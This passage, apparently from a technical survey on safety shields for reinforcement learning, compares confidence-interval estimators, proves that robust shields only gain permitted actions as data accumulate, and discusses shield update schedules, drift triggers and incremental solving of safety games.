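With θ = 0.05, only the smoothed estimate and LUI permit the move after 1,600 visits. At the same frequency of falls, Clopper-Pearson would permit it after roughly 5,000 visits and Hoeffding after about 38,000.

LUI narrows its interval faster because it gives up the guarantee that the interval contains the true probability. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so the interval eventually becomes narrower than the noise. If the true risk is 4%, the interval after 1,600 visits contains it only about 42% of the time, and the upper bound is below it in about 11% of cases. These misses are small; for example, 50 falls in 1,600 moves give an upper bound of 3.7%. This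 may explain how *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) can state that LUI does not guarantee a model containing the true MDP, and also report that it gave tighter models and still sound results in experiments.

The difference between Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson grows with the lookahead. If the agent faces the same hazard at each of 100 steps, θ = 0.05 allows a risk of about 0.05% per step. Even if the agent never falls, Clopper-Pearson needs about 14,800 visits to certify a risk that low, and Hoeffding needs more than 14 million. The PAC estimator of Brorholt and colleagues is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which probably accounts for more of its slowness than the division of the error probability.

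### Outcomes that the agent has never seen

When k = 0, the upper bound falls with every visit but never reaches zero, so a designer who does not know the graph has to assume a minimum probability p_min for every real transition. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds of all the outcomes seen so far and rule out any others once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min.

The number of visits the test needs to succeed depends on p_min and on how predictable the action is. If an action has always led to the same state, the lower bound for that state is (τ/2)^(1/N). With τ = 0.001, the test succeeds after 149 visits for p_min = 0.05, after 757 for p_min = 0.01, and after about 7,600 for p_min = 0.001. An action with two equally likely outcomes needs more visits, over 4,000 for p_min = 0.05, because both lower bounds have to come close to 0.5.

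If the assumption is wrong, a robust shield can treat a dangerous move as perfectly safe. Suppose a move ends in a fall once in 200 times and the designer has set p_min = 0.01. There is about a 2% chance that 757 tries of the move produce no fall, in which case the test deletes the fall from the model.

An unknown graph also means that any state might follow any action, so the error probability has to cover |S|² · |A| possible transitions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 400 states and four actions, that is 640,000 transitions, compared with 4,800 if each action is known to have three outcomes. Hoeffding intervals become only about 18% wider, because their width depends on the logarithm of the number of transitions. A more visible problem in the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues was that few samples sometimes meant no shield at all. In a slippery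 version of Pacman, for instance, the intervals were so wide that no policy could meet the required safety level in the worst case. The version with an unknown graph also needed a minimum number of samples of every action before it could establish which transitions exist.

### Why a robust shield only gains actions

With interval estimates, we can predict the direction in which a shield will change. This requires nested confidence sets, meaning that for every state and action the new set of plausible distributions lies inside the old one. P(s, a) denotes the set of distributions over next states that the intervals allow. The robust safety values follow the same recursion for Vₖ and Qₖ as before, except that an adversary now picks the distribution, so Qₖ(s, a) is the smallest value of Σ p(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) over all distributions p in P(s, a).

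The adversary finds the smallest value by giving each outcome its lower bound, then assigning the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose that an action leads to a safe place with value 1 and probability interval [0.6, 0.9], a ledge with value 0.9 and interval [0.05, 0.3], or a fall with value 0 and interval [0.02, 0.1]. The adversary picks probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the action has a robust value of 0.87. An optimistic shield uses the largest value instead, which is 0.972, with probabilities 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02.

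The claim is that no robust value falls if the sets are nested and the threshold θ, the lookahead h and the bad states stay the same. The proof is by induction on k.

1. For k = 0 the old and new values are equal.
2. Suppose that the new Vₖ₋₁ is at least as large as the old one in every state. Take any state s that is not bad and any action a, and let p be the worst distribution in the new set.
3. The new Qₖ(s, a) is the average of the new Vₖ₋₁ under p. By step 2, this is at least the average of the old Vₖ₋₁ under p.
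4. Since the sets are nested, p also belongs to the old set. The old Qₖ(s, a) is the smallest average over that set, so it cannot exceed the average under p. Hence the new Qₖ(s, a) is at least the old one.
5. This holds for every action, so the largest value over the actions cannot fall either, and the new Vₖ(s) is at least the old one.

An action with Qₕ(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ before the update still meets this threshold afterwards, so the robust shield keeps every such action and may add more. For an optimistic shield, the same steps with the inequalities reversed show that values can only fall, so some actions may stop meeting the threshold but no new ones can meet it.

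If the true model lies in every set, its values lie between the robust and the optimistic ones. Computing both shields therefore sorts the actions into three groups. Actions that the robust shield permits are acceptable under the true model and will stay permitted, while actions that the optimistic shield blocks are too risky and will stay blocked. Only the remaining actions can still change status, and more data on the transitions behind them would settle them. On the platforms, the move from 1 to 2 was undecided while the risk of moving back lay between 0.01 and 0.12, and it became permanently permitted once that interval had narrowed to between 0.02 and 0.045.

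The argument also applies to the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which carries a violation budget from step to step. That shield uses a table β of upper bounds on the probability of a violation from each state. The table is valid if one worst-case step of the recursion never produces a number above the one already in the table. A smaller set cannot make the worst case worse, so a valid table stays valid, and every choice the old shield allowed under that table is still allowed.

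A similar result holds for games. Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, study systems such as a car whose position changes by an unknown function f plus noise. They assume a known range for the noise and a known limit on how fast f changes with position. Suppose the noise is at most 0.1 in either direction, f changes by at most one unit per unit of position, and the car went from 2.0 to 3.1. Then f(2.0) lies between 3.0 and 3.2, so f(2.1) lies between 2.9 and 3.3. If the car later goes from 2.1 to 3.3, f(2.1) must also lie between 3.2 and 3.4, which narrows its range to 3.2 to 3.3. A new sample never widens the range, so the set of places the car might reach can only shrink and the winning region can only grow. This guarantee has no error probability, but it depends on both assumptions being true.

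### Enforcing nesting, and what an empty set means

An interval recomputed from all the data may not lie inside the previous one. For example, after four falls in 100 moves, the Hoeffding upper bound is 0.235, but if the next 20 moves include five falls, it rises to 0.253. Intersecting each new interval with the previous result keeps the intervals nested, because it takes the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. In this example, the upper bound stays at 0.235. If all the separate intervals contain the true probability, so does their intersection. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) credits this observation to the statisticians Darling and Robbins, who published it in 1967.

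The intersection of the intervals can become empty, with a lower bound above the upper bound. In an MDP, the intervals can also be inconsistent when none of them is empty, if the lower bounds for one action add up to more than one or the upper bounds to less than one, so that no probability distribution fits them. If the assumptions behind the intervals hold, the probability that either problem ever occurs is at most the error probability for the whole model, so chance is the least likely explanation. The environment may have changed, for instance because the platform has become slippery. Or the model may be wrong in a way that more data cannot fix, for example because one state stands for two places with different risks and the agent has started to visit the second more often.

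Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, think that when the intersection of confidence intervals becomes empty, drift is the likely explanation in practice. They discuss a system for online experiments that responds by discarding all earlier data, and object that the estimate can then go from very precise to almost useless in one step. For a robust shield, such a reset would bring back the fallback rule wherever it applied at the start.

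Waiting for an empty intersection is also a slow way to detect a change. Suppose the risk of falling when moving back is 4% for 1,600 visits and then jumps to 20%. With Hoeffding half-widths, δ_T = 0.001 and θ = 0.10, the upper bound at the time of the change is 0.089, so the shield permits the move. Without intersection, the upper bound computed from all the data would rise above 0.10 after about 150 more visits, and the shield would block the move again. The intersected upper bound cannot rise, so the shield keeps permitting the move, and the intersection becomes empty only after about 1,700 more visits, about 340 of which end in a fall. An interval built only from data after the change would contradict the old bound after about 310 visits, but nobody knows in advance when to start it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses how to detect a change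 at an unknown time.

Suilen and colleagues adapt LUI to changing environments by capping the prior strength, which limits how much old data can outweigh new data. They tested this on a chain of 30 states, swapping the actions' probabilities after 100 to 100,000 runs. LUI was the only method that found the best policy both before and after the change, and it recovered faster with a lower cap. They left PAC intervals out of this test because the PAC guarantee assumes a fixed distribution.

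### Where the prediction fails

Point estimates rise and fall with the data. With raw frequencies as estimates and a threshold of θ = 0.05, four falls in 100 moves give an estimated risk of 0.040, so the shield permits the move. Two falls in the next ten moves raise the estimate to 0.055, and the shield blocks the move. If the agent then makes the move 20 more times without a fall, perhaps through random exploration, the estimate drops to 0.046 and the shield permits the move again.

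LUI intervals are not nested either. Each new bound is an average of the old bound and the new frequency, so the upper bound rises whenever the new frequency lies above it. After 100 moves with four falls, the interval runs from 0.036 to 0.127. If the next 100 moves include 20 falls, it becomes 0.116 to 0.163. Conflicts, where the new frequency lies outside the interval, grow more common as the interval narrows. After 1,600 visits the interval runs from 0.040 to 0.046, and a new batch of 100 moves agrees with it only if exactly four end in a fall. At a true risk of 4%, about four batches in five will conflict. Each conflict moves the bounds only slightly, but that is enough to change whether an action near the threshold is permitted. Designers could intersect LUI intervals too, but these intervals often miss the true probability, so the intersection would soon become wrong or empty.

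Even when the sets are nested, the prediction can fail if the threshold depends on the best action. Suppose a shield permits an action if its safety value is at least 0.95 times that of the safest action in that state. Actions a and b both start with a robust value of 0.90, so the threshold is 0.855 and the shield permits both. As the proof guarantees, both values rise with new data, a to 0.91 and b to 0.97, but the threshold rises to 0.9215 and the shield now blocks a. The rule of Jansen and colleagues fails in the same way in the earlier example of staying on platform 2.

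Shields with a fixed threshold also have this problem if they use a relative fallback rule. When no action meets the threshold, the shields of Galesloot and colleagues and of Brorholt and colleagues permit the actions within a margin κ of the safest one. For the same two actions with θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, neither reaches 0.95 at first, so the fallback rule permits both. After the update b reaches 0.95, so the shield permits only b. The proof therefore covers actions that met the threshold but not those permitted by the fallback rule. Early in training, nearly all permitted actions can be of the second kind. This is consistent with the drop in reward that Brorholt and colleagues saw after the first update, although their default estimator was LUI, which can also remove actions by itself.

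Changing the settings has similar effects. Lowering θ can remove actions, and so can lengthening the lookahead.

### The error budget over repeated updates

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset recorded by an earlier policy, so a shield can be computed once and its guarantee needs to hold only once. Galesloot and colleagues build an interval MDP from such a dataset with a total error probability of 10%, compute a robust shield, and use it to restrict two existing algorithms that improve on the earlier policy. They ran each experiment 1,000 times in four environments. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the largest environment with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one at every dataset size.

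Each update in an adaptive loop can introduce an error. Brorholt and colleagues divide the 10% error probability over the transitions but not over the updates, so the 90% confidence applies to each model separately. A run of 10,000 episodes with an update every 1,000 produces nine models from data. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 90%. The real chance is probably far lower, because successive models share most of their data, but the guarantee is weak. Intersecting the intervals adds to the problem, because one wrong interval permanently affects the result.

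A designer who plans M updates can divide the error probability by M as well. For 100 transitions and nine updates, this increases Hoeffding's half-width by about 14%. A designer who doesn't know the number of updates in advance can assign update j a share 1/(j(j + 1)) of the error probability, since these shares never add up to more than one. At the hundredth update, the interval is about 49% wider than one computed from the same data with the whole error probability.

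Dividing the error probability over updates is not enough, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of visits is fixed in advance. In a shielded loop, that number depends on the results, because an action whose estimate looks bad tends to be blocked and then gets few further visits. Confidence sequences solve this problem. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with probability at least 1 − α all contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) attributes the difference from ordinary intervals to the placement of "for all t" inside the probability statement. Howard and colleagues prove that this guarantee is equivalent to one that holds at any random time, including a stopping time that depends on the data.

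Their simplest formula, adapted to outcomes that either happen or do not, has the half-width

0.85 · √( (ln ln(2N) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)) / N )

| Visits | Hoeffding, one look | Confidence sequence, every look |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| 400 | 0.097 | 0.124 |
| 1,600 | 0.049 | 0.063 |

Both columns use an error probability of 0.001. The confidence sequence is 26% to 29% wider than the ordinary interval, about the same as a union bound over 100 planned updates, but it allows any number of updates at any time. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only where simplicity matters, since other constructions are tighter. Collecting more data does not fix ordinary intervals. If their half-width is a fixed multiple of 1/√N and someone keeps checking as the data grow, they will exclude the true value at some point with probability one.

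To use confidence sequences in a shield, the designer sets up one for each uncertain transition, indexed by the number of visits to its state and action. The designer divides the error probability only among the transitions. Each visit's outcome comes from the same distribution regardless of why the agent chose the action, so the sequences stay valid under any exploration rule and any update schedule. Intersecting each sequence's intervals does not increase the error probability.

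## Choosing when to recompute the shield

Confidence sequences stay valid under any update schedule, so choosing one is a tradeoff between updating too often and too rarely. Recomputing the shield takes solver time and can disrupt what the agent has learned, but waiting leaves an outdated shield in place, which may block safe actions or permit dangerous ones. A designer can recompute at fixed intervals, whenever the amount of data has doubled, or when an observation suggests that the model is wrong.

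### Fixed intervals

Brorholt and colleagues recompute the shield before episode i whenever i is divisible by the update delay u. Over 10,000 episodes, a delay of 250 produces 40 shields and a delay of 2,000 produces five. The first shield is always computed without data. The next table gives their results for five delays with the default robust shield. Each cell shows the final policy's reward, then its probability of ending an episode unsafely, averaged over 100 runs.

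| Environment | u = 250 | u = 500 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,500 | u = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
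| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

Updating the shield more often did not make the final policy safer in every environment. In aircraft, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 12.9% to 7.0% as the delay between updates grew, with almost no loss of reward. In antlion, both short delays gave negative rewards and about 10% unsafe episodes. In sinkholes, short delays gave the best rewards but slightly more risk. In gravity, the shortest delay was the safest, but the agent's reward was negative. The percentages describe the policy after training, so the table does not show which delay caused the fewest accidents during training.

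Brorholt and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but their account of the aircraft results suggests one reason. In that account, a robust shield keeps the agent on the first tolerable route it finds. An earlier first update uses less data, so the agent may commit to a route before it has seen many alternatives. The sweep cannot confirm this, because u sets both when the first update happens and how often later ones follow.

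The first update also temporarily reduced reward in antlion, sinkholes and gravity. It moved the shield from its fallback rule to the threshold θ, which changed the permitted sets so much that the agent was in effect training in a different environment. The new shield probably blocked some steps of the agent's learned routes, and the agent had tried many of the newly permitted actions only in its occasional random steps, so its Q-table held little information about them. A faster solver would not prevent this drop.

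Recomputing the shield at fixed intervals also spaces the updates poorly. If data arrive at a steady rate, the second data-based update uses twice as much data as the first, which shrinks the Hoeffding confidence intervals by 29%. The ninth uses only an eighth more data than the eighth and shrinks them by about 6%, but it takes the solver as much work as the second.

### Doubling epochs

A schedule that waits for the data to double gets the 29% every time. The standard version comes from UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. UCRL2 has no shield and no safety requirement. It keeps a set of plausible models, computes the policy that would earn the most in the best of them, and follows that policy until it has learned enough to justify computing another. The time between two computations is an epoch. (The paper calls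 it an episode, but it has nothing to do with returning to a starting state.)

Let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent took action a in state s before the current epoch, and v(s, a) the number of times during it. The epoch ends when the agent reaches a state s where the policy's action a satisfies

v(s, a) ≥ max{1, N(s, a)}.

So an epoch at most doubles the count of any pair of state and action that the agent has used before, and it ends when the agent would use an untried pair for the second time. The test takes one comparison per step. The number of epochs grows only logarithmically with the number of steps T, for S states and A actions:

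1. Every epoch except the last ends when the agent is about to repeat a pair that was new in that epoch, or one that it has already used as often in that epoch as in all earlier epochs together.
2. There are SA pairs, so new pairs end at most SA epochs.
3. A pair that ends K further epochs has doubled its count K times, starting from at least one. Its final count n is therefore at least 2ᴷ, and K is at most log₂(1 + n).
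4. The final counts of all pairs add up to T. Since the logarithm flattens as n grows, the sum of log₂(1 + n) is largest when every pair has T/SA visits.
5. The number of epochs is therefore at most 1 + SA + SA · log₂(1 + T/SA).

Jaksch and colleagues round this bound up to SA · log₂(8T/SA), which holds for T ≥ SA. For 400 states, four actions and a million steps, their bound is about 19,660 epochs, and the unrounded one is about 16,500. Ten times as many steps would add only about 5,300 epochs.

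In the worst case, the agent works on one state-action pair at a time, so each computation uses new data on only that pair. If every policy cycled the agent through all 400 states, and the action taken in each state rotated among the four from epoch to epoch, nearly every epoch would double the counts of 400 pairs, and a million steps would contain only 41 epochs. About two thirds of the worst-case updates occur while the pair that ends the epoch has fewer than 100 visits. These updates improve a shield little, because the pair's interval is still wide after so few visits. Replacing max{1, N(s, a)} with max{100, N(s, a)} removes them and lowers the worst case to about 5,700 updates.

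A schedule that takes much less computation ignores the individual pairs and recomputes the shield each time the total number of steps doubles. The updates fall at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288, which makes 20 in a million steps. The table compares the schedules, assuming episodes of 100 steps and a solver that needs one minute per shield.

| Schedule | Updates in a million steps | Solver time |
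|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 episodes | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Total steps doubled | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Any pair doubled, agent cycles evenly through states and actions | 41 | 41 minutes |
| Any pair doubled, at least 100 new visits, worst case | about 5,700 | 4 days |
| Any pair doubled, bound in the UCRL2 paper | about 19,660 | 13.7 days |

The extra updates under the UCRL2 rule keep the Hoeffding interval in use at most 41% wider than the one the latest data would give, for every state-action pair with at least one visit before the epoch began. Recomputing only when the total number of steps doubles gives no such bound. For example, suppose the agent has used a pair ten times by step 524,288 and then finds a route that uses it 5,000 times. The shield uses none of the new data until step 1,048,576.

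Doubling has a second justification, which would hold even if the solver took no time. Jaksch and colleagues bound the regret, which is the reward lost compared with always following the best policy. In their proof, each epoch can add up to D to the regret, where D is the average number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. A new policy may send the agent to different states, and the agent collects little reward on the way. A new shield can force the same kind of journey. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs*, a paper from June 2026, still uses the doubling rule and bounds the number of epochs by the same argument.

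Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, show that algorithms of this family still go through stretches of poor play late in a run, and that these stretches get longer over time. If the agent starts on a bad policy whose actions already have many visits, doubling makes it repeat them as many times again before it can change policy. Boone and Gaujal replace the factor 2 with 1 + f(t), where t is the step at which the epoch began and f shrinks towards zero. With f(t) = 1/√t, an epoch that begins at step one million ends once a pair with 10,000 visits has had about ten more, instead of 10,000 more. The worst-case regret keeps the same order, and the regret after a switch to a bad policy grows logarithmically with time instead of linearly.

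Their result concerns reward, but a shield that wrongly permits a risky action has the same problem, and repeating that action can cause a crash. The new rule requires more computation because the agent could use a state-action pair with 100 visits only once before the next update, and the number of epochs can grow faster than logarithmically. This is practical when each computation takes milliseconds.

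### Triggers

A trigger starts an update when the agent observes something that does not fit the current model. When the graph is not known in advance, the simplest rule is to recompute the shield if the agent takes action a in state s and lands in a state outside Post(s, a). Each possible transition can trigger this update only once, so 1,600 state-action pairs with three outcomes each cause at most 4,800 updates, however long the run. A safety game does not use transition frequencies, so it needs only one other trigger, for when the data rule out an outcome.

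For learned probabilities, the natural trigger for recomputing the shield is an estimate that leaves its old interval. The LUI estimator already tests for this when it looks for prior-data conflicts. But recomputing at every conflict would cause many needless updates, because most batches conflict by chance once the interval has become narrow.

A better test computes a separate interval from the new data and recomputes the shield only if this interval does not overlap the old one. In the earlier example, where the risk of moving back from platform 2 jumps from 4% to 20% after 1,600 visits, Hoeffding intervals separate after about 310 further visits, during which the agent falls about 62 times. Clopper-Pearson intervals separate after about 55 further visits and 11 falls. Both take longer if the new batch began before the jump. A designer who runs the test after every visit should use confidence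 sequences.

None of these tests measures whether the change affects the shield. An additional check that takes little compute can do this. After each visit, it updates the intervals for that one pair, recalculates its Qₕ(s, a) from the stored values of the next states, and triggers a recomputation of the whole shield if a permitted action has dropped below 1 − θ. This check can miss small changes that add up. On a road of 100 steps with a risk of 0.04% at each, the total risk is 3.9%. If every step's risk rises to 0.06%, the total becomes 5.8%, above a threshold of 5%. Recalculating any single step with the old stored values still gives about 3.9%, so the check does not trigger a recomputation. A scheduled update is needed to catch such a change.

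Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023), in *Fear Field*, used prediction errors to trigger changes to the shield. In their test, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid with 16 holes, and a small neural network predicts where each move will take it. After 350 episodes the floor becomes slippery, and every move carries the robot two squares instead of one. As soon as a prediction is wrong, the shield also forbids every square whose distance from a hole is no more than the size of the error. The system then collects 1,000 samples and retrains the network. It lifts the extra ban only after 800 steps in a row match the predictions.

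The chance of reaching an unsafe state was 0.77% with no shield, 0.0156% with a shield that only retrained its model, and 0.0018% with a shield that also used the temporary ban. With the ban, the robot never reached an unsafe state in 60% of the 50 trials, but it took longer to find a new route. In two trials it never recovered after the floor returned to normal, because it kept heading into the same unsafe state and gathered no useful data for the network. The experiment had no randomness, so a single wrong prediction proved that the model was out of date. If the robot can slip by chance, one slip doesn't prove this, so the trigger has to be a statistical test.

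A designer who expects changes but has no test to detect them can restart on a schedule. Jaksch and colleagues prove a regret bound for UCRL2 in an environment that changes ℓ − 1 times, if the algorithm discards its data and starts again at steps ⌈i³/ℓ²⌉ for i = 1, 2, 3, …. With four changes in a million steps, this means about 290 restarts, the last ones about 10,000 steps apart. Each restart would return a robust shield to its fallback rule, so this schedule suits problems where mistakes reduce reward but do no damage.

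### Danger first, permission later

An outdated shield can allow actions that have become too risky or block actions that have become safe, and the first error is more serious. Suppose the agent moves back from platform 2 once per episode when the risk of falling jumps from 4% to 20%. If the next update is 1,000 episodes away, the agent falls about 200 times before the shield can react, compared with 11 times under the Clopper-Pearson trigger. If the risk had instead dropped from 20% to 4%, the same delay would keep the agent on a less rewarding route for 1,000 episodes.

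When the confidence sets are nested and the settings stay fixed, a robust shield keeps every action that met its threshold. An old robust shield is then at least as strict as the new one, so delaying recomputation does not reduce safety. Under the same conditions, an optimistic shield's values can only fall, so an update can only remove actions. Until the shield is recomputed, it may still permit actions that no longer meet the threshold. A designer who chooses an optimistic shield to encourage exploration therefore needs to recompute it more often than a robust one.

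There are two reasons not to wait too long to recompute the shield when new data lower the estimated risk of an action. First, while the fallback rule is in use, an old robust shield may permit actions far above the threshold because nothing better has been certified. This is the usual situation early in training. Once one action in a state meets the threshold, a new shield makes the agent safer by blocking the riskier ones. Second, waiting limits exploration, because an agent that stays on its old route collects no data on a better one.

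The bias towards danger can also go too far. A system that blocks an action whenever its estimate looks bad, and reconsiders only much later, will block many harmless actions after runs of bad luck. These mistakes last because a blocked action gets data only from random exploration. The trigger for blocking an action should therefore require evidence that chance rarely produces, such as intervals that don't overlap or an outcome that the model had ruled out.

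The system can block the suspect action within a step and run the solver afterwards, but the block alone is incomplete. In version 3 of the platforms, blocking both moves on platform 2 leaves the agent there with no permitted action, and an agent on platform 1 can still move to platform 2 until the full computation blocks that move.

### Picking a schedule

The following procedure uses solver time, episode length and the rate of new data. The example run has a million steps in 10,000 episodes. Each step takes 0.02 seconds, so an episode lasts two seconds and the whole run about five and a half hours. The solver takes one minute.

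1. Set a solver budget. If training stops while the solver runs and the designer accepts a 10% longer run, there is time for 33 updates. This rules out the plain UCRL2 rule. If the solver runs alongside training, each new shield arrives 30 episodes late.
2. Find the earliest useful update. With θ = 0.05, the upper bound for an action that has never ended in a fall drops to 5% after about 150 visits with Clopper-Pearson intervals, 190 with LUI and 1,520 with Hoeffding. If the agent takes the important actions about once per episode, a robust LUI shield has little to gain from an update before episode 200. Hazards that recur within the lookahead need more data.
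3. Test the first update at that point and at a much later one, such as episode 1,000, in a simulator or a short pilot run. The results in antlion and aircraft suggest that the earliest useful update can be too early for the agent.
4. Double from there. Starting at episode 200 gives updates at 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400, which uses six of the 33.
5. Keep the remaining 27 for triggers. Check for an excluded outcome after every step, and for separated intervals on the pairs the agent has just used after every episode. When a trigger fires, block the suspect action at once and start the solver.
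6. If several triggers fire while the solver is running, let it finish, then run it once more on the latest counts.
7. Watch where the data go. When the agent moves to a new route, pairs with little data start to fill up quickly, and the next scheduled update may be thousands of episodes away. Bring it forward if any pair on the new route has doubled its count and gained at least 100 visits since the last update.

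## Updating the winning region when transitions change

A trigger often fires because a single transition has changed, and most of the old winning region W is then still correct. Updating the old result can take far less computation than solving the whole safety game again. How much the update can reuse depends on whether the data added an outcome to the model or removed one. Changes in probability that leave the graph unchanged do not affect W.

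### Spreading the losing region backwards

The losing region L consists of all states outside W, including the bad states. The procedure in the first section rechecks every state in every round. On a model with 400 states and 4,800 transitions, that can mean 400 rounds of 4,800 checks, or 1.92 million checks. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to avoid this repetition. It builds L outwards from the bad states and looks at each transition at most once.

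For each state s, the search keeps a count c(s) of the actions that still look safe. For each state t, it also keeps a list of the state-action pairs (s, a) that can lead to t.

1. Set c(s) to the number of actions in s. Put the bad states into L and into a queue.
2. Take a state t out of the queue and go through its list.
3. For each pair (s, a) on the list without a mark, mark it as unsafe and lower c(s) by one.
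4. If c(s) has reached zero and s is not yet in L, put s into L and into the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

Each state enters the queue at most once, so the algorithm runs in O(m) time, where m is the number of transitions. At the end, the permitted set of each state in W consists of its unmarked actions.

The marks are necessary because an action may have several outcomes in L. Without them, the search would subtract the same action more than once, and c(s) could reach zero while s still had a safe action.

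### Adding an outcome

Adding an outcome can never bring a state back into W, so everything in the old L stays there and every mark remains valid. The search can simply carry on from where it stopped. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and lands in t, which the model had ruled out:

1. Add (s, a) to the list of t.
2. If t is in W, stop.
3. If t is in L and the pair has no mark, mark it and lower c(s) by one.
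4. If c(s) is now zero, put s into L and into the queue, and resume the search.

The table follows the platform example through its first three versions.

| Version | New outcome | Safe actions left on 0, 1, 2 | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2, 2, 2 | {fall} |
| 2 | staying on 2 may cause a fall | 2, 2, 1 | {fall} |
| 3 | moving back from 2 may cause a fall | 2, 1, 0 | {fall, 2} |

In version 2, the update marks one action and stops because platform 2 still has another safe action. In version 3, the count for platform 2 reaches zero, so the search goes through the two entries in that platform's list. Staying on 2 is already marked. The search marks moving from 1 to 2, which leaves platform 1 with one safe action, and ends without examining platform 0.

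The saving is larger on a larger map. With 100,000 states, four actions per state and three outcomes per action, there are 1.2 million transitions, and the average list has 12 entries. If a new hazard removes five states from the winning region, the update reads about 60 entries, which is fast enough to do between two steps of an episode. With the backward search, the system can block the suspect action and the actions that lead towards it at the same time, whereas blocking only the suspect action, as in the previous section, leaves the others available until the solver finishes.

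A single addition can still take a lot of computation. If a corridor of 10,000 states ends in the only place where the agent can rest, and that place turns out to be dangerous, the whole corridor joins L. But each state joins L at most once, and the search reads its list only then, so any number of additions takes about as much computation in total as solving the final game once.

A designer may also want to know which parts of W could still be lost after future discoveries. In *On-The-Fly Solving for Symbolic Parity Games*, Laveaux, Wesselink and Willemse (2022) answer this question for a more general class of games in which some edges are still unexplored. They show that a player's win survives every later discovery if the opponent cannot force the play to a position where the opponent may still gain new moves. They also prove that this criterion is the best possible, because if a win does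 not meet it, some later discovery could change the winner.

To apply this to a shield, the designer assumes that any action whose recorded outcomes may be incomplete could end in a bad state, then solves the game. If the data are complete for platforms 0 and 1 but not for platform 2, the winning region is {0, 1}. Later data about platform 2 cannot make platforms 0 and 1 unsafe, and version 3 is the worst case.

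### Removing an outcome

After a removal, the old shield stays sound because every action it permits still leads only to states in the old W. The agent can keep using it while the update runs. If the removed outcome belonged to an action in a state in W, then W does not change. The only possible effect is that the action becomes permitted, which happens when all its remaining outcomes lie in W.

If the state was in L, it and other states that lead to it may now be safe. The obvious method is to run the search in reverse. When all the remaining outcomes of an action lie in W, the update clears the mark, moves the state into W and checks the pairs on that state's list. In version 4 of the platforms, this correctly returns platform 2 to W.

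This method never marks a dangerous state as safe, but it can miss states that have become safe. Suppose the only action in state p leads to state q or to the bad state, and the only action in q leads to p. Both p and q are in L. Once the data rule out the bad outcome, both are safe because the agent alternates between them forever. But the recheck leaves both in L because each state's only action still leads to the other, which is in L.

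The recheck fails because it restores only the states from which the agent can force a return to the old W. The agent in p or q stays safe without ever reaching the old W. Such groups of states are common, since an agent that circles a room or patrols a route stays safe in the same way.

### Ranking states by how soon they lose

The remedy is to store more than the membership of L. The rank r(s) of a losing state is the number of steps within which the environment can force a bad state from s. Bad states have rank 0 and states in W have rank ∞. For every other state,

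r(s) = 1 + maxₐ min r(t),

where the minimum runs over the outcomes t in Post(s, a). The agent picks the action that delays the loss longest, and the environment picks the outcome that brings it soonest. The rank is also the round in which the first section's procedure deletes the state, so the finite ranks have no gaps, and no losing state can have a rank above n, the number of states that are not bad.

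Removing an outcome takes an option away from the environment, so ranks can only rise. The update works as follows:

1. Keep all the old ranks and put the state whose action lost an outcome into a queue.
2. Take a state out of the queue and apply the formula to it.
3. If the result is higher than the current rank, store it and put every state that can lead there into the queue.
4. If the new rank exceeds n, set it to ∞, which means that the state is in W.
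5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the example, n is 2. The old rank of p is 1, since the environment can cause the loss at once, and the old rank of q is 2. After the removal, p can only lead to q, so its rank rises to 1 + 2 = 3. That exceeds n, so p is winning and its rank becomes ∞. The rank of q then becomes ∞ too, so the update identifies both states as winning.

*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011; journal version 2014) introduced this kind of update for games. The objective is repeated reachability, also called a Büchi objective, in which player 1 tries to visit certain states infinitely often. A shield fits this setting if the environment plays as player 1 and each bad state gets a transition to itself, so that reaching a bad state once means visiting it forever.

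Their proof that the update ends at the correct ranks relies on the fact that raising the formula's input ranks never lowers its output ranks.

1. Starting every rank at zero and applying the formula until nothing changes gives the true ranks of the new game.
2. The old ranks are at least zero, so starting from them cannot end below the true new ranks.
3. The old ranks are also no higher than the true new ranks, and the formula leaves the true new ranks unchanged. So starting from the old ranks cannot end above them.

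By the same argument, the update can start from ranks that are too low, which only slows it down. Starting from ranks that are too high can make it stop too early, which results in a losing state being marked safe.

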